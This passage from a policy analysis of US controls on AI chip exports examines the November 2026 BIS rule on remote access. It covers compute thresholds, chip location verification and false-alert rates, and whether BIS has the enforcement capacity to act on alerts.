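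Renting chips was on firmer legal ground than buying them. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to its export rules and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

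### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS changed its position with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, but the public can still comment on it, in this case until January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The remote-access controls are in section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

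The rule still regulates the chips and not the rental itself. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer chips that will go into certain data centers. A seller would have to work through these questions:

1. **Is the product covered?** The control applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A foreign-made server is covered even if the controlled chip makes up only a small part of its value.
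2. **Who will use the data center?** The control applies if the users include a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts. So does a company that gets its access indirectly, for example through a reseller.
3. **How much computing power will those users get?** The threshold is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across linked data centers. Facilities are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
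4. **What does the seller know?** The seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of this use at the time of the transaction. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer if a seller deliberately avoids the facts.
5. **Does the exception apply?** The license requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on social media or products in an online shop.

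If the seller needs a license, BIS decides on the application case by case. This license requirement applies worldwide and is separate from the rule's new one for chips going to five countries.

The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original export.

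Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by February 17, 2027. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", according to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Applying in time is apparently not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow to decide.

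### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data center can provide to Chinese companies before the control applies. For the H100, this is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
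|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 | About 300 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | About 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 | About 42 |

This is a low threshold for a large AI company. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would have a total TPP of about 1.3 billion, roughly 108 times the threshold. Five of the 500 racks would exceed it.

But the threshold still leaves room for serious work, because TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long someone uses them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year, or about 6.1 million chip-hours, without crossing the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on comparable chips to train its V3 model in 2024. Many useful models can be trained at roughly that scale, though frontier models now need far more.

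A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments. None of the providers would need a license, and they might not know about each other.

It is less clear how BIS will count several Chinese customers at one site. If two unrelated companies each rent 400 H100s, they exceed the threshold together but not individually. The rule refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power as issues for industry to comment on, and suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

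### Evidence that could enforce the rule

An investigator would have to establish who the customer's ultimate parent is, how much computing power the customer received, and what the seller or operator knew. Most of that evidence is in company records.

The first step is to check customers' identities. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. BIS also expects data centers to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. These checks should easily identify ByteDance, but they would work less well on a new Singaporean company with a local director and an owner in the British Virgin Islands. Resale is even harder to detect, because if a Malaysian reseller rents 1,000 H100s and sublets them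 to a laboratory in Shenzhen, an honest data center operator may know only about the reseller.

Billing records can narrow the search. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month. A data center probably has few customers that pay that much, so an auditor could start with the largest accounts and ask where the money comes from. A small reseller with a monthly bill of $1 million should be able to name its own customers.

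Usage logs can show how much computing power each customer received. A cloud operator's scheduling system normally records which account had which chips, and when. But if the operator rents out whole servers, its logs may show only that a customer had them. If it just leases space to another company, that company will have the logs.

The exception for recommender systems makes the allocation logs more important, but applying it requires knowing what kind of work the chips were doing, which the logs do not record. ByteDance, for example, needs recommender systems for its video apps and also develops language models, and both can run on the same chips. Operators generally avoid looking at their customers' data, and a customer can give a job any name.

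Wise (2026) made a similar point about a remote-access bill in January in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, writing that companies would need better due diligence, customer verification and transaction-level documentation. Audits would then have to test whether those documents are true, since the Supermicro case allegedly involved false leases and a friendly auditor. Customer lists are also easier to falsify than a warehouse full of servers.

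US agents would also need help from the operator or the local government to see a Malaysian data center's accounts. Malaysia said on November 12, 2026, that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Such a law could give Malaysian officials access to records that BIS can't obtain itself. The officials would have a reason to share those records, because Washington may impose penalties such as import restrictions and new license rules on countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

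### Finding the sites with enough chips

Tracking can help investigators decide where to look. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to figures from its trade minister reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). That averages about 200 megawatts per site, while 760 H100s need only about 1 megawatt. Power demand alone would therefore rule out very few sites.

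A chip registry could rule out many more. Some data centers mainly host ordinary software for online shops and social media, and may have few controlled chips. BIS could add up the TPP registered at each address, list the sites able to cross the threshold, and rank them by size. If 30 of the 117 had enough chips, BIS could ask those 30 for their customer records first. Nvidia and the server makers could produce a rough version of the list from their sales records today, but it would miss chips that had since moved or changed hands.

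Sites below the threshold would still need some attention because of the rule on linked data centers. Two sites with 500 H100s each would together cross the threshold if they worked as a single system for a Chinese customer. A registry could group sites by operator, but investigators would need network diagrams or information from technical staff to determine whether the sites were linked.

The registry could also help an auditor check an operator's accounts. Suppose 5,000 chips reply from a site, but the customer invoices cover only 3,000. The operator should be able to explain the other 2,000, which may be idle, used by the operator itself, or used by a customer left out of its accounts. Power readings from Fleet Intelligence could show whether the chips are idle. Comparing chips with invoices would not catch an operator that billed a cooperating local company for the Chinese customer's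 use, because the invoices would still account for all the chips.

BIS could go further and require owners to register their largest customers alongside their chips, though no location check could confirm those names.

### Can authorities just cut off rented chips?

Some people worry less about remote access than about smuggling because a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips within minutes. The United States has no practical way to recover a chip smuggled into a data center in Shenzhen, whereas a chip rented out from a data center in Johor stays in Malaysia, which wants to keep buying American technology.

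Recent events in Malaysia partly support this. Mustaffa reports that after the Entity List decision on Megaspeed and its six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry quickly had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. If operators comply, the companies will lose access to chips without anyone having to seize them.

But although closing an account stops a customer from training more models, the provider can't take back a model the customer has already trained. A company may need only a few months to train a model, and it can then copy the model to China over the internet or carry it there on hard drives like those the engineers reportedly took to Malaysia. The provider also has to find out who the customer is, which raises all the same problems with resellers and hidden owners.

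Operators may not want to cut off their best customers either. The ByteDance deal would have increased Aolani's hardware about 25-fold, so losing that customer could ruin the company. The threat of future export restrictions gives operators a strong incentive to cut off a customer if they plan to keep buying Nvidia chips, but a much weaker one if they already have all the chips they need.

Over several years, renting is on balance less dangerous than smuggling, because access can be cut off and a Chinese company can't count on keeping it. But the ability to cut off access offers little protection against a single training run that nobody notices in time.

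Restricting rentals could also make location tracking more useful, even though tracking can't enforce the restriction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. If rentals are restricted, some of these companies will probably turn to smugglers instead. Smugglers may also have more chips to buy. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators that have already bought chips for Chinese customers could be left with expensive hardware and no one to rent it to, so it would make sense to check their sites often.

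### Earlier deployments and the Remote Access Security Act

The legal status of arrangements made before November 2026 is disputed. BIS said in advisory opinions that renting out computing power was not an export, but its November 2023 requirement covered any chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China. If Aolani bought 36,000 chips mainly to serve ByteDance, it is unclear which of the two companies the chips were for. Nvidia's statement that the deal was legal fits the reading that they were for Aolani. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely.

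Prosecutors would struggle to prove willfulness in these older cases, because BIS's published opinions appeared to permit the practice. BIS's May 2026 guidance was also lenient, letting "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips already in use "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a required license. But BIS did not define a bona fide operator, as Holland & Knight (2026) points out, so operators can't be sure they qualify.

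The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing power. The Act would let BIS apply export controls to remote access itself if the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

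This could matter if an operator challenges the November rule. A data center that has owned its chips for years could argue that it exports and transfers nothing when it signs up a Chinese customer. BIS says the chips' use has changed, but a court might not accept that, because the agency said for more than a decade that cloud computing was outside its rules. The Act could also cover chips inside the United States. No hardware is exported when a Chinese company rents those chips remotely, so the November rule doesn't appear to apply.

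Passing the Act may not close the gap completely. IAPS finds that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends expanding the definition. The Senate had not passed the bill when the November rule came out, and the bill is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders reportedly agreed to include in the annual defense bill.

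## How many alerts would be false, and what does a silent chip mean?

In most of the smuggling cases, location checks would have produced missed replies, not replies from China. A missed reply is weaker evidence of diversion if honest owners' chips often miss checks too. There seems to be no published rate, but even a few percent could make most alerts false, because honest owners' chips probably far outnumber diverted ones.

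### Innocent reasons for an alert

| Cause | What the system records | How an honest owner could prove it | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or rerouted network | A reply too late to rule out China | A faster reply on a retest, or the internet provider's routing records | Some for distance error; none found for false alerts |
| Registry error | A chip that does not match its entry | An invoice with the serial number | None found |
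| Resale | Silence, or a reply from a new site | A sales contract and the new owner's confirmation | None found |
| Relocation | Silence, then a reply from a new site | A mover's invoice and a new lease | None found |
| Repair | Silence | A maintenance record | About 0.45% of chips replaced a year at one US center |
| Storage and spares | Silence | Switching the chip on | None found |
| Isolated network | Permanent silence | An on-site audit | None found |
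| Retirement | Permanent silence | A disposal record | None found |

Indirect routing can make replies very slow. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At 100 km per millisecond, a chip that replies in 356 ms could be up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow doesn't rule out any location.

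The choice of server also affects the distance estimate. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* describes a home test in British Columbia in September 2024, in which Amazon's cloud responded several times faster than Microsoft's. The Microsoft times were long enough to allow for a distance across the Pacific. The calculation seems to multiply the whole round trip by 200 km per millisecond, which doubles the distance, but the gap between the two clouds is large even after correcting for this.

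After informal experiments with real response times, IAPS thought that a check might fail to confirm a lawful location in more than half of cases. This estimate appears to apply to a strict version of the test, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS expected calibration to reduce the failures somewhat. A well-placed server can also make a lawful location easy to confirm. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo replies to a server in Osaka in about 9.3 ms, fast enough to rule out China.

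An unsigned proposal with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located computers with a median error of less than 100 km. But false alerts come from the worst few percent of location estimates, which a median doesn't describe. The proposal's examples of this accuracy are from Europe and the United States, whereas most of the alleged smuggling went through Southeast Asia. The proposal says that accuracy in permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

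Hardware failure is the cause of false alerts with the clearest measured rate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. In a fleet of 2,000,000 chips, that would mean about 9,000 replacements a year. If the registry took a month to record each one, only about 750 failed chips would be silent and unrecorded at any time. But if owners never reported their dead chips, the unreported ones would exceed 2% of the fleet after five years. Poor record-keeping could cause many more false alerts than the failures themselves. The 0.45% rate excludes temporary faults, such as a broken power supply that silences all eight chips in a server.

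New chips could be silent in larger numbers, since many are still in transit or in a warehouse. If owners bought 1,000,000 chips a year, about 250,000 would have been bought within the last 90 days at any time. Those chips wouldn't raise alerts under the 90-day deadline assumed for the Supermicro case. But if a tenth of them missed the deadline because data centers opened late, that would add about 25,000 silent chips every quarter.

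Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so those chips would never reply. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues for the bill, points out that such sites could use on-site audits or certifications instead. The registry would have to record which method applies to each chip, or every chip at an isolated site would look missing.

Nvidia may already have the best evidence on false alerts, because it could count how many GPUs covered by Fleet Intelligence miss a check in an ordinary month. Its November 30 announcement did not include this figure. The count might also understate false alerts among chips in general, because owners who installed the software while it was optional may have better-connected chips than average.

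The public dispute over feasibility doesn't settle the question. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement them. Nvidia may be able to build the checks, but the association may still be right that nobody has tested them at scale.

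### An illustrative base rate

Suppose a government tracks 2,000,000 exported chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. These numbers and the rates below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Group | Chips in the group | Share raising an alert | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| Lawful chips that fail a check | 1,980,000 | 0.5% | 9,900 |
| Lawful chips that are silent | 1,980,000 | 3% | 59,400 |

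If no lawful chips were silent, there would be 25,900 alerts, and about 62% of them would be true. Adding the silent lawful chips raises the total to 85,300 and cuts the true share to about 19%. The 80% detection rate allows for some deliberate evasion by owners.

An agency has to deal with silent chips somehow, because the diverted chips in the known cases would probably have been silent. If all 16,000 true alerts came from silent chips, an agency that investigated only failed checks would be left with 9,900 alerts, all of them false.

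The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 19% result.

| Assumption | True share if halved | True share if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips diverted | 10% | 32% |
| 80% of diverted chips raise an alert | 10% | 22%, at the maximum of 100% |
| 0.5% of lawful chips fail a check | 20% | 17% |
| 3% of lawful chips silent | 29% | 11% |

The diversion rate matters most, followed closely by the rate at which chips go silent for lawful reasons. The agency can't choose how much smuggling there is, but it can reduce lawful silence by making it easy for owners to report repairs, sales and retirements. Effort spent on making reporting easier would probably help most.

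An increase in the failed-check rate from 0.5% to 1% matters little, but the plausible range is much wider. If half of all lawful chips failed the check, as in IAPS's pessimistic case, there would be more than a million false alerts, and only about 1.5% of alerts would be true. A government should therefore measure this rate in each region before it relies on the checks.

The share of alerts that are true could also be higher than 19%. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so a diversion rate of 1% for a fleet of 2,000,000 may be too low. If smugglers had diverted 5%, about 55% of alerts would be true. False alerts are a bigger problem if smuggling is rare, but then there is also less reason to track chips.

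### Narrowing down the alerts

Nobody should send an inspector after each of 85,300 chips. A sensible process would start with cheap steps that clear many chips at once:

1. Group the alerts by server, site and buyer. If whole servers go silent together, 85,300 chips fill about 10,700 servers, and those may sit at only a few hundred sites. IAPS expects that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company than individual chips.
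2. Retest the chips. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if they stay suspicious. Each test would use the fastest of about 20 replies, since congestion only slows replies down.
3. Ask the owner for proof, such as a repair record, a resale contract or a signed reply from a chip that the owner has just switched on.
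4. Rank the remaining groups by quantity, country and purchase history. Suppose 800 chips are silent in Malaysia, and their six-month-old buyer has just ordered 2,000 more. They should rank far above 12 silent chips at a German university that has reported every repair for five years.
5. Send an inspector to the groups at the top of the list.

Retesting works well against congestion, which is temporary, but not against a permanent change of route, which would slow every retest. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual response time could mean that someone has moved the chip, or only that the data center's connection has changed. Investigators can check the messages' path and ask the internet provider about its network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that these network records could be particularly valuable for chips near the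 border of a restricted country, though they would not be enough on their own.

An owner often has to show a silent chip physically to prove that it still has it. Avellar and Grunewald describe live video tours in which an auditor tells staff which racks to open. They also propose requiring an owner to send specific chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose an owner claims to have 1,000 silent chips in storage but has only half that number. If the agency picks five at random, the chance that the owner can produce all five is about 3%.

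*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates mail-in and video inspections as less robust than location checks. That may be right for chips that are running, but location checks don't work on spares stored on a shelf. CSET recommends using location checks to generate leads and physical inspections to follow up on them. Its cost comparison, *Export Controls*, also favors combining location checks with a small number of inspections.

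Asking for proof before inspecting warns a guilty owner. This hardly matters for most alerts, because the likely explanation is a repair or a delay in opening a data center. For a large group of chips with a suspicious purchase history, the agency may do better to inspect first.

### A thousand chips that fall silent together

Suppose the 2,000,000 chips are spread over 2,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, and 3% of lawful chips are silent for unrelated reasons. A typical site would have about 30 silent chips, and more than 50 would be very unusual. If all 1,000 stop replying on the same day, something must have happened to the whole site or its connection, such as a power cut, a new firewall, a move, a bankruptcy or diversion.

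An investigator can check most of that short list in a few days, because power cuts end and moves leave invoices. But if a thousand silent chips belong to 300 different owners, there may be hundreds of separate explanations, most of them mundane, and each would account for only a few chips.

A silent group of chips is not necessarily much more likely to have been diverted than a single silent chip. Suppose smugglers have emptied 20 of the 2,000 sites and 16 of those raise an alert, while 2% of the lawful sites, about 40, have gone dark for innocent reasons. Then 16 of the 56 alerts are true, or about 29%. That is only somewhat better than the 19% for individual chips, but the agency now has 56 sites to ask about instead of 85,300 chips. If 90% of the honest owners can prove their explanations and 10% of the smugglers can pass off false ones, about 18 sites remain, and 14 of them are real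 cases. These numbers are also illustrative, and they depend heavily on how hard the proof is to fake.

When chips went silent is another clue to why. Chips that replied from Johor for two years and stopped when the lease ended have probably moved to another building. Chips that have never replied since delivery more closely match the alleged Supermicro scheme, especially if their buyer keeps ordering more.

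Grouping works less well for small shipments. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. An agency could hardly overlook 10,000 chips missing from one site, but a handful would look like ordinary failures. If the policy aims to limit China's total computing power, failing to detect small shipments is tolerable unless there are a great many of them.

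Neighboring machines could provide some evidence about individual chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm each other's presence. These checks show that the machines are together but don't show where they are. If one machine can also reply to an outside server, though, it could provide evidence about neighbors that have no internet connection.

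### Who pays for the mistakes?

Lawful owners would bear much of the burden of false alerts. They would have to open their firewalls to the checks, keep the registry up to date and answer questions about chips that have done nothing unusual. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that responsible US companies would spend time and money reporting false positives while smugglers carried on largely undisturbed. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that the bill could strain security teams that already struggle to maintain old equipment.

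The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that operators already collect more revealing data than a chip's rough location, including its temperature and power use. This answers the privacy complaint well, but it doesn't address the harm a false alert could cause, which depends on what happens after the data arrives.

The routine work is probably cheap. Nvidia's software is free, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that running a network of trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Wrongly delayed shipments could cost more. If BIS held an order of 1,000 chips for 30 days while an honest cloud company looked for its paperwork, the company would lose about $1.4 million in rental income, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Nine such delays in a year would cost more than the highest estimate for the servers.

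Small companies would probably suffer most from false alerts. A large cloud provider has staff who track every repair, but an operator with 200 chips in Jakarta may have one technician and a spreadsheet. Many of the neoclouds that Nvidia now requires to use its software are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A second owner would then not need to fix the first owner's records, and resale would probably cause fewer false alerts. Owners would still have to tell that body when they sold or moved a chip.

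### Should persistent silence count as a violation?

There are good reasons to penalize silence in some form. If silence had no consequences, an owner with something to hide could stay silent. The owner also knows, or should know, where the chips are, and so can explain a missing reply much more easily than BIS can investigate it.

In the illustrative example, a rule that made silence a violation would catch 59,400 lawful chips along with at most 16,000 diverted ones. It would punish owners for power cuts and for keeping spares, and their liability would depend on a system with an unknown error rate.

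*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Huizenga offered for the defense bill in June. It would let Commerce require a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted. The rule would have to allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. Breaking the rule would violate US export control law, so failing to report a silent chip could be a violation even though the silence itself would not be.

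The number of silent chips reported depends heavily on how the reporting duty is worded. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a narrower duty, under which companies notify the authorities only if they obtain credible evidence of diversion or tampering. One silent chip is not credible evidence of either, but it does fail to confirm that nobody has diverted it. Under Huizenga's wording, most of the 59,400 silent lawful chips could be reported to BIS if their owners didn't fix them in time. Under the narrower duty, almost none would be, but BIS might not hear about most of the diverted chips either. The amendment also leaves Commerce to clarify who has to report, so a chipmaker, a reseller and an owner could each assume that it was someone else's job.

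The best rule would probably require owners to explain why a chip is silent, rather than require every chip to reply. The UK has a similar rule for cars. An owner can keep a car off the road without insuring it, but has to declare this. A chip owner could declare that a chip is a spare, under repair or on an isolated network, and BIS could check a sample of the declarations. Making a false declaration would be a violation, and so would ignoring repeated requests for one.

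Waiting would also help separate honest owners from smugglers. Suppose that each month, half of the remaining silent lawful chips either start replying or have their silence explained to BIS's satisfaction, while all 16,000 diverted chips stay silent. The diverted share of the silent chips would rise from 21% at the start to 35% after one month and 68% after three. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some honest owners would never respond and some smugglers would give plausible explanations.

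Three months is enough time for a smuggler to divert many more chips, though. In the Supermicro case, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks. BIS could reasonably ask sellers to hold new orders from a buyer with a large group of silent chips well before it treats the silence as a violation. A hold would hurt an honest buyer, so it should end as soon as the buyer accounts for the chips.

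To set these deadlines sensibly, BIS would need to know how long lawfully held chips normally stay silent. CSET recommends a testing period in which companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate any of them. If BIS recorded why chips went silent and for how long during that period, it could set a deadline that most honest owners would meet.

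## Do enforcement agencies have the capacity to act on alerts?

Even after false alerts have been reduced, someone has to go and look for the chips. That would mainly be BIS, whose few hundred enforcement staff cover every controlled product in the world. BIS could probably visit every site where a large group of chips had stopped reporting, but not many others. It has also failed to follow up on much smaller numbers of checks.

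### Who would receive an alert

Nvidia would see an alert first if its own software produced it. Under Huizenga's amendment, the report would then go to BIS, probably to its Office of Enforcement Analysis. Analysts there choose which foreign companies BIS visits. They can also put a buyer on an internal watch list so that its license applications get extra scrutiny, but they can't search a building or arrest anyone.

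Special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act on alerts. According to the bureau's archived page *Export Administration*, they may make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas, and seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally. These powers are of little use abroad, such as in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. There, BIS relies on export control officers, special agents posted to US embassies and consulates, who visit companies and ask to see the goods. If the owner refuses, the officer can only record the check as "unverified".

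Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates smuggling, and the FBI, which handles counterintelligence, could take on cases that BIS can't staff. BIS already has agents working in 14 FBI offices and two HSI offices. Federal prosecutors would need much more than an alert to bring charges. Foreign customs and police can enter a site in their own country without the owner's consent, but because they enforce their own laws, they would usually need evidence of a local offense, such as a false customs declaration.

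### Budgets, staff and overseas posts

The enforcement side of BIS has grown since 2024, and the administration wants to more than double it again.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Staff posted abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $86 million | 247 | 12, as of mid-2025 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The others come from July 2026 testimony by the head of BIS (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). US fiscal years end on September 30. The last row is only a request, and Congress had not set the 2027 budget as of June 2026 (Sheppard Mullin, *More Guards, No Guides*, 2026).

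About 150 of the staff in mid-2025 were criminal investigators. According to a budget document, BIS field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and HSI agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10. Another passage in the document gives the BIS average as 26 cases plus 19 leads. Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". An agency asking for money has a reason to stress its workload, but the gap with the FBI and HSI is large.

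The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven officers and one analyst:

| Post | Staff | Countries and territories listed for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | None listed |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
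| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 | None listed |
| Ottawa | 1 analyst | None listed |

This list may be out of date, or Kessler's figure of 25 may include posts that BIS has yet to fill. The Singapore post matters most for chips. Its one officer covers both Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries that appear most often in the alleged smuggling routes. The list doesn't show any post covering Thailand or Indonesia. Kessler did not give the locations of the newer posts, some of which may be in Southeast Asia.

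### Departures since 2025

BIS was short of staff before the recent departures. *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (Government Accountability Office, 2025) found that 52 of BIS's 585 positions, or about 9%, were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, reports that the bureau's headcount fell by 101 people, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026.

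The best-documented losses were in licensing, where nearly a fifth of the staff left. Enforcement also lost experienced people. Reuters reported in 2025 that the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement was leaving and that posts for export control officers in China were unfilled.

Congress then raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, mostly for enforcement, and the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July. It is unclear how close it came. In a July 29 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025 and how many it had replaced.

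Staff departures from the licensing side of BIS can also delay investigations, because its engineers determine whether a product needed a license and testify about this in court. In mid-2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 investigators. If it hires more investigators without replacing the engineers who leave, cases could stall at a later stage.

### How many sites could BIS visit?

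BIS carried out 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023, according to GAO. In fiscal 2024 it completed just over 1,440 in 60 countries. These checks cover all the goods BIS controls, and some happen before shipment to test whether a buyer is genuine.

The 1,440 checks a year come to 120 for each of the 12 overseas staff. This slightly overstates their workload, because agents based in the United States also travel abroad to do some of the checks. The table assumes that a visit to a data center takes as long as two ordinary checks, since the officer has to choose servers and have them switched on. It shows how many visits BIS could make if its overseas staff spent 10% or 25% of their checking time on chip alerts.

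| Staff abroad | Ordinary checks a year | Chip sites a year, at 10% of the time | Chip sites a year, at 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,440 | 72 | 180 |
| 25 | 3,000 | 150 | 375 |
| 65 | 7,800 | 390 | 975 |

Suppose the illustrative fleet of 2,000,000 chips from the discussion of false alerts produces 85,300 new alerts a year. BIS could make 150 visits if 25 staff abroad spent 10% of their time on them.

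| What BIS visits | Visits needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert separately | 85,300 | About 570 years |
| Every server with an alert | 10,700 | About 71 years |
| Every site with an alert | About 2,000 | About 13 years |
| Sites that have gone completely silent | 56 | Between 4 and 5 months |
| Silent sites whose owners can't explain why | 18 | About 6 weeks |

Which sites officers visit matters far more than how many officers there are. Raising the overseas staff from 25 to 65 would allow 2.6 times as many visits, while visiting only completely silent sites would cut the number of visits needed by a factor of about 1,500. Even the 12 staff of mid-2025 could have visited all 56 of those sites in a year.

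A smuggler could respond by removing only some of the chips from each site. If BIS lowered its threshold to catch this and found 500 suspicious groups, paperwork might clear about two thirds of them, as in the earlier example. That would leave 160 or so, slightly more than BIS could visit. BIS could set the threshold to match its capacity, but smugglers would benefit from knowing the threshold.

There is also a local shortage that the worldwide total doesn't show. If half of the 56 silent sites were in Singapore and Malaysia, visiting them would take nearly half of one officer's year, on top of that officer's ordinary checks in three countries. Three officers could manage this work much more easily.

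Each visit that confirms diversion creates a case, so the earlier example would produce 14 cases from its 18 unexplained sites. If each case needed two people full-time for a year, the 14 cases would occupy 28 of about 150 investigators. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the first of two recent audits, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026). A backlog could therefore build up even if officers visited every site on time.

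### Would tracking save labor or add to it?

The Institute for Security and Technology reports that members of its working group value location checks mainly for narrowing down where regulators look. On this view, an agency that can't monitor every chip could concentrate on those that stop responding or turn up in the wrong country. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that technical signals can't substitute for a stronger BIS. It also points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, which means many unresponsive chips may just be idle.

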